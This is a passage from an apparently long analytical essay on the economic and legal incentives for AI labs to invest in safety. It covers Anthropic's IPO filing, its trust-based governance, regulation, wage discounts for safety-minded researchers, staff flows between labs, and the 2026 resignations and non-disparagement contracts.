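Anthropic also acknowledges the commercial pressure. It says that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than it can develop and test matching safety measures. Mowshowitz concludes from the document that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it treats slower development as something the whole industry should adopt together.

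In its prospectus, Anthropic discusses reputation mainly as something it could lose. It warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could do it "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. The same dispute sent Claude to the top of the download charts. Consumers who admired Anthropic's refusal could switch apps for free, but defence contractors had to consider whether using Claude would lose them government work. Anthropic's reputation among people worried about AI is also insecure. In November, more than 1,000 people signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company".

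Anthropic says that its public positions and its executives' remarks have drawn criticism from influential figures and may draw more. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for the company's staff. A lab that attracts researchers from abroad by taking a public stand on safety might then find it harder to bring them into the country. Anthropic still expects to keep speaking about AI policy and supporting political groups.

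Mills calls the document unusually candid, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety, so that it can sound as much as possible like a normal company. Both can be right, since Mills compares the document with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Amodei, for instance, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it barely covers the risks to everyone else. This is a fault in the law as much as in the company, because a prospectus exists to inform people who might buy shares.

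A lab takes a bigger risk by lying in a prospectus than in a blog post. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, has an important falsehood or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If a lab sold $50 billion of shares while falsely claiming that it tests every model before release, and the price fell by a tenth when the truth came out, it could owe investors up to $5 billion. A lab that tests every model can make the same claim without that risk.

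But companies face much more legal risk for falsely reassuring investors than for alarming them needlessly. An investor who was told that the models might escape human control would struggle to claim later that the company hid the risk. Such warnings protect the company, so a careless lab with good lawyers would include them too. Outsiders learn more from specific statements of fact, such as the number of models that broke into outside systems or the name of the body that must approve a release. General promises to take safety seriously are usually too vague for a court to find false.

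Liability also depends on someone discovering the falsehood, and quickly. No regulator vouches for what a company writes, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) makes plain, and buyers must bring this kind of claim within three years of the offering. If outsiders have a 10% chance each year of finding out that a lab has skimped, they will find out in time in about 27% of cases. At 1% a year, the figure is about 3%. (A separate antifraud rule allows up to five years, but investors then have to prove that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly.)

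Investors have not obviously rewarded safety so far. A Reuters report that appears as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* puts Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, which shows that investors will tolerate the company's safety commitments but not that they pay extra for them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might value the shares less because of the company's legal duty to consider the public. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes treats misbehaving AI as an operational risk that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower deployment and a loss of trust among business customers. That gives shareholders a reason to want safety, but only insofar as failures would cost the company money.

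### Whether the company's structure reassures outsiders

Customers who can't judge a product might still trust a seller that has little to gain by cheating them. Henry Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) explains many nonprofits this way. Someone who pays a relief agency to feed people overseas can't tell whether the food arrived. Hansmann calls this contract failure, because a contract doesn't protect a buyer who can't tell whether the seller has kept it. A for-profit agency could deliver less and give the savings to its owners, but a nonprofit is barred from distributing its surplus to the people who control it, so they have less reason to skimp. They can still waste the money or pay themselves large salaries.

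Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so unlike a nonprofit, it can distribute profits to its shareholders. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the directors balance these interests, so someone harmed by Claude who owns no shares could not enforce this duty. Nonprofits have trouble raising money because they can't sell shares in their profits, and a lab that needs hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power could hardly give up the right to sell them.

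The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closer to Hansmann's idea. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose most of the board.

| Class of share | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | None |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, including for the other directors | None |
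| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| A | Public and other shareholders | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None in most cases | Yes |

The founders' 50.1% means that ordinary investors cannot outvote them and force the company to put profit first, but also that outsiders have to trust the founders. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. Employees could use this power well, since they know more than outsiders about what the company is doing. But many employees of successful start-ups own part of the company and get rich if it grows. Hansmann's argument depends on the people in charge having nothing to gain from skimping, and Anthropic meets that condition only to the extent that the trust has final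 control.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who could stop a release once the company has promised it to customers and reserved the computing power. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessments are adequate. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much the same danger. This is a real check, but Sharma asks whether it would survive a missed revenue target, and suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch.

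Outside shareholders have little power to enforce the trust agreement. To sue, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. A tenth of a company worth $1.5 trillion would cost $150 billion. The real threshold is lower because some shares don't count towards the total, but still only very large investors could meet it.

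*What could be more topical on the EAF*, from the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, includes the charge that Anthropic's trust and board are weak and open to investors' influence. The Reuters report stresses how well the structure protects Anthropic from investors, but the two can both be right, because a company that is safe from a shareholder revolt can still badly need money. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand for its models.

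OpenAI raises the same question, because it has a nonprofit foundation and a business with profit-seeking investors. Hansmann's restriction applies only to the foundation. Either lab's structure would reassure outsiders more if they had seen its independent members stop a profitable release against management's wishes.

### What governments reward and punish

A lab might spend on safety to discourage governments from regulating it. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett described how this works for pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Citizens who want a stricter law have to spend time and money organising and lobbying for it. If companies cut pollution enough on their own, the law no longer seems worth that effort.

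Suppose a strict law on AI would be worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 30. People will campaign if labs do nothing, but not if labs voluntarily provide safety worth 71, because the law would then add only 29. If campaigning costs 90, labs need to provide only 11. So companies do more when the threat of regulation is greater, as it is when campaigning costs less. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence of this in American data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their emissions more when membership of conservation groups, which the researchers used to measure the threat, was higher.

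In this theory, self-regulation can leave everyone better off, because companies avoid a stricter law and citizens avoid the cost of fighting for one. But citizens have to know what they are getting. American factories must report their toxic emissions, so people could see whether the air and water were getting cleaner. They can't check a lab's safety in the same way. In the example, a lab that provided 20 but persuaded the public it was providing 71 would still forestall the law. Labs threatened with regulation might then publish many safety policies while adding very little safety.

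Forestalling rules can't be the whole explanation for what labs do, because a lab that takes safety seriously may want rules for everyone. If it slows down alone, its rivals can take its customers, whereas a law would slow them all. A less flattering possible motive is that a lab that already meets a standard gains when the law makes its competitors pay to meet it. Either motive would fit Anthropic's preference for industry-wide action. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards never reduce safety training, which gives some support for them. A standard that is too strict could still lead firms not to use AI or drive the lab out of the market.

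Governments can also punish a lab for its stand on safety, as the Trump administration did to Anthropic in February. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The prospectus also mentions a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the risk that export controls will return, but these could have other causes. The designation is the clearest case of a penalty that followed directly from a lab refusing to relax its limits.

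The administration may have objected less to Anthropic's limits than to its defiance. If OpenAI's terms really were similar, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for demanding. Another lab might decide to keep its limits but avoid a public fight over them. That would please the government, but the lab would miss out on the admiration Anthropic won from consumers, who knew about Anthropic's limits only because of the fight.

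Governments also punish apparent carelessness. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in. But caution doesn't always keep a lab out of trouble. The contract Anthropic lost was worth at most $200 million, little more than a day's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The designation could cost it far more, because military contractors and other businesses that don't object to Anthropic's limits may still avoid the company for fear of a dispute with the Pentagon.

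## Why hiring safety-minded researchers can justify alignment spending

Some safety-minded researchers will take less money to work at a lab they believe is careful. This wage discount saves the lab money, so even a lab that cares only about profit has a reason to pay for alignment work.

People have long weighed pay against what they think of a job. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) quotes Adam Smith, who thought eighteenth-century opera singers and dancers earned "exorbitant rewards" because their work was discredited. He expected that if the public came to respect these performers, more people would take up the work and the pay would fall.

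### Shared aims in place of pay

Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), worked out how much an employer gains from hiring people who share its aims. In their model a worker takes on a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, e, is the probability of success, and it costs the worker e²/2. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. A worker who believes in the employer's mission also gets satisfaction worth θ from success, and so chooses

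e = b + θ.

Caring about the mission therefore has the same effect on effort as a bonus of the same size. Suppose success is worth 0.8 to the employer and the worker has no good alternative. The most profitable bonus is then half the difference between the value of success to the employer and its value to the worker. A worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.4 and succeeds 40% of the time. A worker who values success at θ = 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 50% of the time.

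AI researchers have excellent alternatives, so rival offers determine the bonus an employer must pay. If a worker who cares only about money requires a bonus of 0.6, a motivated worker requires only 0.4, and either would succeed 60% of the time, the employer expects a profit of 0.24 from the motivated worker and 0.12 from the other.

The discount in this case equals θ, which depends on how much the worker cares, not on the going rate. If a bidding war raised the going rate from 0.6 to 0.8, the discount would stay at 0.2 but fall from a third of the going rate to a quarter. Besley and Ghatak think something like this happened in American hospitals. As competition in health care increased, nonprofit hospitals tied their top managers' pay more closely to financial results, perhaps because those managers could now earn more at for-profit hospitals.

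An employer can also change its mission to suit the people it wants to hire. Suppose a lab wants to do only the alignment work its customers demand, while the researchers it hopes to hire want to do much more. Besley and Ghatak solve an example in which both sides equally dislike moving away from their ideal mission, and the most profitable mission is halfway between the two ideals. The lab gives up some of what it wanted, but its researchers work harder for a smaller bonus.

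This works only if the employer can bind itself to the compromise. Otherwise it will hire people and then do what it wanted all along, and applicants who foresee this will ask for full pay. Besley and Ghatak call the danger "mission drift" and suggest guarding against it with a board of trustees and managers who believe in the mission. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a board of roughly this kind, though the company says that large enough supermajorities of its stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

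### What studies of applicants and workers found

It is hard to measure how much pay people give up for work they value. The best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom, so comparing different people's jobs can hide the pay they give up for that freedom. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) avoided this problem by comparing the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist in its sample had received. Offers with more room for science came with lower pay, including among jobs outside universities, but only when compared with other offers to the same person.

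Not every scientist would accept lower pay to be able to publish. In *The Price of Silence*, Roach and Sauermann surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing, and some would have given up publishing without extra pay. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates and found others who were unwilling to give it up. Publishing also helps scientists get their next job, so those who accept lower pay to publish may be investing in their careers.

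Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List tested the appeal of a good cause more directly by setting up a real data-collection company and hiring 170 part-time workers in 12 American cities. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes the experiment. People who asked about the job received an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour, and some emails added that the work would benefit underprivileged children. Mentioning the children raised interest in the job by 26%, while the higher wage raised it by 33%. Those attracted by the cause also worked faster and for longer hours.

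In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Vanessa Burbano (2016) measured how much less pay workers would accept from a socially responsible employer. She advertised short jobs on two online marketplaces and told only some workers about the employer's good works. On Elance, where freelancers bid for jobs, the workers who were told bid 44% less. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for very small tasks, the average worker hardly responded, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded. A survey suggested that these workers expected a responsible employer to treat them fairly too. If so, part of any wage discount comes from self-interest, and a lab could get that part by being known as a decent employer.

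Rauter's *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?* found a smaller effect in a large experiment on a Latin American job site. Brazilian job seekers rated realistic but invented job postings, and they valued signs of environmental and social responsibility about as much as extra pay equal to 10% of the average. Highly educated people valued these signs most.

Good works can also make employees behave worse. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 online workers to transcribe images and paid them partly in advance. Workers could easily cheat by taking the money and doing nothing, or by reporting that readable images were unreadable. When the employer promoted its good works, 24% more of them cheated. (In an earlier version of the study, with more than 3,000 workers, the figure was 20%.) List and Momeni attribute this to "moral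 licensing", in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to do some harm. Chicago Booth reports that the effect was strongest when the employer said it was giving to charity on the workers' behalf.

In a second experiment, which comes closer to a wage discount, List and Momeni took the money for charity out of workers' pay. Cheating rose by 25% when they redirected 5% of the wage and by 53% when they redirected 29%. But some workers may have cheated because they resented earning less. In contrast to these results, American workers in a survey by Burbano and Chiles (2018), described in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, said they would be less likely to lie to a socially responsible employer.

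People may also respond badly if they think the employer has an ulterior motive. Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier found that employees thought better of a company that simply gave to charity than of one that did so after market research had shown it would help the business. Meier concludes that good works fail once they become a marketing tool. List disagrees, and expects employees to accept good works as sincere even when they raise profits. If Meier is right, a lab that funds alignment research to hire more cheaply will succeed only if applicants don't notice its motive.

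### Whether the discount survives very high pay

The people in these studies earned far less than leading AI researchers do. Burbano cites an estimate that the average worker on Mechanical Turk made $4.80 an hour. The studies support the view that some people will give up pay for a cause, and Burbano's results suggest that the best workers may give up the most. But the studies can't show what percentage pay cut a researcher earning $2 million a year would accept.

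AI researchers might accept a larger or smaller percentage pay cut than data-entry workers would. A researcher who gives up 15% of $2 million still has $1.7 million, and may miss the money less than a data-entry worker would miss 15% of $11 an hour. But the researcher could instead keep the $300,000 and donate it to safety research elsewhere. Besley and Ghatak assume that donating to a cause is a poor substitute for working on it, partly because people like to be involved themselves. That assumption is less convincing when one person's donation could pay another researcher's salary.

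Paying researchers partly in shares makes it hard to observe whether they accept lower pay for the sake of safety. A researcher might accept a smaller offer from a lab because they expect its shares to rise, and this would look the same in pay data.

### What the discount could pay for

A hypothetical lab employs 1,000 researchers at a going rate of $2 million a year each. If 40% of them are safety-minded and each accepts 15% less pay, the lab saves $300,000 on each of 400 people, or $120 million a year. That would pay for a substantial alignment team of about 70 more researchers at the reduced rate.

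If the lab spends $10 billion a year on computing, $120 million would cover only 1.2% of it. Giving alignment research a fifth of the lab's computing would cost $2 billion. The lab's whole research payroll at the going rate is also $2 billion, so savings on pay could cover that cost only if every researcher were safety-minded and worked for nothing.

The lab also gains if safety-minded researchers stay longer. Suppose its reputation for care cuts their yearly departures from 80 to 40, and each departure costs $2 million in recruitment and lost work. The lab then saves another $80 million a year. The largest gain could come from a few people with rare skills. Finding a way to get 1% more out of the lab's computing is worth about $100 million a year.

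| Gain to the lab | Invented assumption | Value per year | Share of computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage discount | 400 researchers each give up $300,000 | $120 million | 1.2% |
| Retention | 40 fewer departures at $2 million each | $80 million | 0.8% |
| Scarce skill | Three extra recruits, each worth 1% of computing | $300 million | 3% |
| Total | | $500 million | 5% |

The last gain is the most speculative, because it assumes that the three recruits would not have joined a lab that seemed careless and that nobody else at the lab would have found the same improvements.

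The $120 million saving also depends on the lab bargaining with each researcher separately. If it pays everyone in the same job the same salary, it has to offer $2 million to attract the 600 who don't care about safety, and the other 400 get $2 million as well. The lab then saves nothing on pay, although it should still find safety-minded researchers easier to hire and keep.

These totals are upper limits on what the lab would spend for this reason alone. If a $50 million alignment team is enough to convince applicants that the lab is careful, spending another $70 million won't help the lab recruit. And if AI takes over more of the research, the discount will matter less. With half the researchers and twice the spending on computing, the saving on pay would fall from 1.2% of the budget to 0.3%.

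### When the discount disappears or pays for something else

A researcher has no reason to take a pay cut to join one careful lab if another careful lab offers full pay. If all labs look equally careful, they compete for the same researchers and can no longer hire them at lower pay.

Labs can still have an incentive to take care, however, because a lab that fell behind on safety would have to pay researchers more. Schneider and colleagues found higher wages in Swiss industries that people consider immoral, even after allowing for many differences between workers and jobs. They then set up small experimental labor markets that differed only in whether the work involved dishonesty and harm to a charity, and wages were higher where it did. In the invented example, if all labs paid the full rate, a lab that became known as careless might have to offer its 400 safety-minded researchers $300,000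 more each to keep them. This would cost it $120 million, the same amount a lab would save by being the only careful one.

Safety-minded recruits may also spend their time making models more capable. If 300 of the 400 do so, the lab's reputation for care has mostly helped it build more powerful models at a lower cost. The gain from scarce skill in the table is all of this kind, since an improvement that stretches the computing budget also speeds up development. How much this adds to the risk depends on what these people would have done otherwise. If they would have built the same models at a less careful lab, joining this one may do some good, but if they would have stayed out of AI, the lab's reputation has sped up the race.

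Applicants also know much less about a lab than its employees do. The people who answered the data-collection advertisement had only an email to judge by, and applicants to an AI lab can draw on its published research, its public statements and what friends there will tell them. A lab that looks careful but isn't gets the discount until its new employees find out. In a fast-growing lab, many employees won't have had time to find out. If the number of staff doubles every year, at least half of them have been there for less than a year.

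### When employees can enforce real safety work

Employees can reveal carelessness that outsiders can't see. Suppose 100 employees know that a lab is skimping, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of saying so publicly. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 63%. In the earlier reputation example, where skimping saved the lab 6 a year, raising the detection probability from 1% to 63% would reduce the premium needed to keep the lab honest from 67 to about 1. If only ten employees knew, the detection probability would be just under 10% and the premium about 7.

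So it matters how many employees can observe the work. A researcher who trains a model to write code may not know that another team skipped a test, especially if the lab restricts information about sensitive projects. Those who do know can report that the lab took less care than it promised, but they may be unable to say how dangerous the model is, because the lab doesn't know either.

Employees also have to be able to leave. High pay helps, since someone who has earned $2 million a year can live on savings for a while. But a researcher who quits may forfeit shares the lab has promised but not yet handed over, and one from abroad may lose the right to stay in the country. A rival lab can replace the lost shares and sponsor a new visa, whereas a small charity probably can't match the money. Researchers who quit may therefore lose the least by joining another AI lab, which may be no more careful.

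Finally, employees have to be free to speak. If a contract forbids departing staff to criticise the company, outsiders see that somebody resigned but not why. Such a contract also undermines the 63% estimate, which assumes that the 100 employees decide independently, because it can silence all of them at once. Employees who stay can press for changes internally, but managers have more reason to listen if they know that those employees could resign publicly.

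Resignations can also leave a lab with fewer people who object. In a second experiment, Schneider and colleagues fixed the number of jobs, so turning down immoral work did not reduce the amount done. Workers who took the job could pay to reduce the harm. Anyone who cared only about results should have been as willing to take this job as a job that did good, but the more moral workers still tended to avoid it. Safety-minded researchers might likewise avoid a careless lab even when they could do more good inside it.

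However, people who took the immoral jobs paid to reduce harm more often than people in the moral jobs paid to increase the good they did. Schneider and colleagues aren't sure why, but one possibility is that the immoral jobs paid better and so left people with more money to spend.

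## What hiring and resignations at AI labs show

If safety-minded researchers will accept lower pay to work at a lab they believe is careful, their job moves should partly reflect that preference. In recent years many have moved to Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety. But Anthropic has also had a popular product, fast-rising shares and many vacancies, any of which could have attracted them.

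### Where researchers have gone

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that studies tech hiring, found in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of a group of employees for two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, describes the group as people hired over the previous two years. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, says they joined between 2021 and early 2023. Jackson's dates make more sense, because two-year retention can't be measured for people hired less than two years ago.

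Anthropic was a small company then. If it hired 100 people in that period (a hypothetical number), it kept only two more of them than it would have at Google DeepMind's rate of 78%, and chance alone could shift its retention rate by about eight points either way. The gap with OpenAI is harder to explain by chance.

SignalFire also found that engineers' moves between OpenAI and Anthropic favoured Anthropic by eight to one, and that moves between DeepMind and Anthropic favoured it by nearly 11 to one. Neither Nolan nor Jackson says whether these ratios account for the labs' different sizes. If a lab with 1,000 engineers and a lab with 200 each lost 2% of its engineers to the other, 20 would go one way and four the other, a ratio of five to one, even though neither lab was more attractive. SignalFire expected some of the flow from DeepMind, whose team was larger and had been there longer, but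 still called its scale striking.

Zeki Data, a British firm, has newer and broader figures. It used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, excluding managers, executives and interns. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports how many people each lab hired for every one who left.

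| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year retention, people hired 2021 to early 2023 (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Hires per departure (Zeki) | 22 in 2025 | 5.7 in 2025 | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 3 in 2025 |
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | 152% | 97% | 27% | not reported |

DeepMind's figure covers a single quarter, and a later one than the others, so its last place is not directly comparable. Its decline is clearer from its own history. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about 12 people for every one who left. In 2022–23 it made 49% of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%.

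Public information can also miss people who leave quietly. Jackson mentions two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without updating their profiles. When a lab has few departures, missing a few can noticeably change its ratio of hires to departures. A lab with 110 hires and five known departures has a ratio of 22, but counting two missed departures would lower it to about 16.

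### Whether safety explains the moves

Fast growth raises the number of hires per departure even if nobody becomes more loyal. If a lab's staff grows by a fraction g in a year, and departures equal a fraction d of the staff it started with, then hires per departure are

r = 1 + g/d.

With Zeki's figures, this gives about seven departures a year for every 100 researchers at Anthropic and about 21 at OpenAI. If OpenAI had kept that departure rate but grown as fast as Anthropic, its ratio would have been about 8.4 instead of 5.7. Growth therefore explains only a small part of the gap. (The estimate is rough, because the growth rates seem to be averages over several years while the ratios cover only 2025.)

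Rising share prices are a stronger rival explanation for why Anthropic's employees stay. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion in 2023 and $61.5 billion in March 2025, so an employee still waiting to receive shares worth $100,000 at the first price would have given up roughly $1.5 million by leaving. Most people would stay for that much money even if they didn't believe in a cause. But OpenAI's shares also rose enormously and it kept a smaller proportion of its employees, while DeepMind kept 78% with shares in Alphabet, which rose far less. DeepMind's contracts may have helped, because they reportedly barred some researchers from joining a competitor for six to twelve months after they left.

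Most of the people in SignalFire's retention figure joined Anthropic before it released Claude in March 2023, so Claude's popularity with programmers can't have attracted them. It could have led them to stay, and it probably attracted many later hires.

Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan that their colleagues were leaving because of cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they were listed. Safety was not among the reasons they gave. The leavers' destinations fit this account. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If most of them had moved because of concern about safety, Meta would probably not have attracted almost as many people as Anthropic.

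Researchers may also want to publish. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Zeki thinks this weakened DeepMind's appeal. Stern's study of biologists found that scientists would accept lower pay for more freedom to do science, so a lab could attract people by offering that freedom without being any safer.

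Sometimes the two motives are hard to separate. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack machine-learning systems, moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025. In a blog post about the decision, *Career Update*, Carlini wrote that making language models safe was increasingly important and complained that DeepMind's leadership did not support publishing high-impact research on security and privacy. Finding and publishing a model's weaknesses is safety work, so a researcher who wants to do it has both motives for preferring a lab that allows it.

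Other prominent recruits gave quite different reasons for moving. Jan Leike, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in 2024 and said that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, made the same move that August to concentrate on alignment, but left for another start-up about six months later. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI founder, joined Anthropic in May 2026 to use Claude to speed up the first and most expensive stage of training. In announcing the move, Karpathy cited formative years ahead for language models and a wish to get back to research. Such a recruit could save a lab a great deal of computing, and nothing in the announcement suggests that safety was the attraction.

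The available comparison of pay at Anthropic and OpenAI is poor. Miami Herald's *Anthropic just scored major win in escalating Al talent war* compares median pay of about $600,000 for Anthropic's software engineers with about $1.15 million for OpenAI engineers at one fairly senior level. A median for all engineers will naturally be lower than pay at that level. The same article puts senior engineers at Anthropic on $316,000 in salary and $247,000 in stock, which total less than the supposed median for all its engineers, so the figures probably come from different samples. It also credits SignalFire with finding that Anthropic pays meaningfully less than OpenAI, but that finding does not appear in the Fortune article it cites.

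Even a sound comparison would have to account for people expecting their shares to rise in value. Anthropic was discussing a valuation of $900 billion in May 2026, and by the autumn Reuters was reporting an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Stock worth $247,000 at the first valuation would be worth about $412,000 at the second, ignoring any new shares issued in between.

Dario Amodei attributes Anthropic's success to its mission. When Meta was making enormous offers in 2025, he refused to match them and said Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought". He said some Anthropic employees would not even talk to Mark Zuckerberg. But Sam Altman made a similar claim about OpenAI, saying that none of its best people had accepted Meta's offers. Chief executives have an incentive to say this whether or not it is true, and staff at either company might have turned Meta down because they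 expected their own shares to do better.

Safety probably attracts some people to Anthropic, especially alignment researchers. That would fit the wage-discount model, in which only some recruits need to care about safety. But staff flows between labs would look much the same if most people had moved for money, computing power or friends. The labs' recruiters could better distinguish these motives, because they know which candidates turned down a higher offer from a rival.

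### What people who resigned told outsiders

Resignations could matter more for what they reveal than for the cost of replacing staff. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of public exposure rose to 63% when 100 employees knew of a lab's skimping. The 2026 resignations revealed much less about such skimping than their publicity suggests.

Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic was the most widely read resignation statement, with more than 115 million views. He had worked on training models for three years, mostly at OpenAI. According to *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up money makes it easier to believe that Coxon meant what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right.

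Coxon mostly reported a judgment about the race. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure would eventually make it cut corners. Customers could not learn from this whether Anthropic had skipped a test. His comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI was more informative, because few people have worked at both. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's understood the danger and raced anyway.

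Two people who still worked at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed parts of this. Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team and was speaking personally, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, and that researchers still have no reliable way to align these systems. It is to Anthropic's credit that its staff felt able to write this. Their openness also creates the false-alarm problem described earlier, since a lab that lets its staff talk will produce more alarming quotations than an equally dangerous lab that keeps them quiet.

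Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August. Benton (2026), *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues more broadly that competition makes every leading lab spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. Benton thinks luck is part of the reason Anthropic has had no incident as severe as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The claim about underspending is close to what the economic models predict, and Benton saw a lab's safety work from inside. But Benton gives no figures for what any lab spends, so outsiders still can't tell how large the shortfall is.

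Benton was moving to METR, an independent evaluator, and hoped to show that outside checks are possible. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that Josh Engels was also moving from Google DeepMind to independent safety research. Moves like these may help outsiders more than a public warning, because a former employee's knowledge of a lab becomes more outdated with each new model, while an evaluator with access can keep examining the lab's models.

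David Robinson perhaps knew the evidence that OpenAI shows the public better than anyone. He led its work on safety transparency, was the main drafter of its current Preparedness Framework (the policy for handling severe risks), and oversaw safety reports for 12 major model releases, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese technology report. He resigned after three and a half years and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture was broken. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson thinks OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards guarantees periodic failures, which get bigger as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

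OpenAI has always been open about this method, which it calls "iterative deployment" and presents as a way to learn from small failures before large ones become possible. Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports, added the opinion that the method isn't careful enough. That opinion should carry some weight with readers of those reports, even though it doesn't identify any false statement in them.

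爱范儿 quotes online commenters who wanted anyone leaving an AI lab for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they held and had sold, because it is easier to act on conscience after getting rich. Disclosure would be useful, but people who can afford to leave are the most able to speak, and being rich doesn't make them wrong about how a lab is run.

### Contracts that kept people quiet

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper's Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* revealed that some former OpenAI employees had been silent because of a contract. OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to forfeit shares worth about 85% of his family's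 net worth.

Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI said it had never used that power. It dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also barred criticism. He said people who had signed them were free to say so and to raise safety concerns.

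Coxon, Benton and Robinson all openly criticised their former employers in 2026, which would have been much riskier under OpenAI's old terms. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has protected employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not clearly protect employees who post on X or talk to an outside evaluator.

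### The three dismissals at OpenAI

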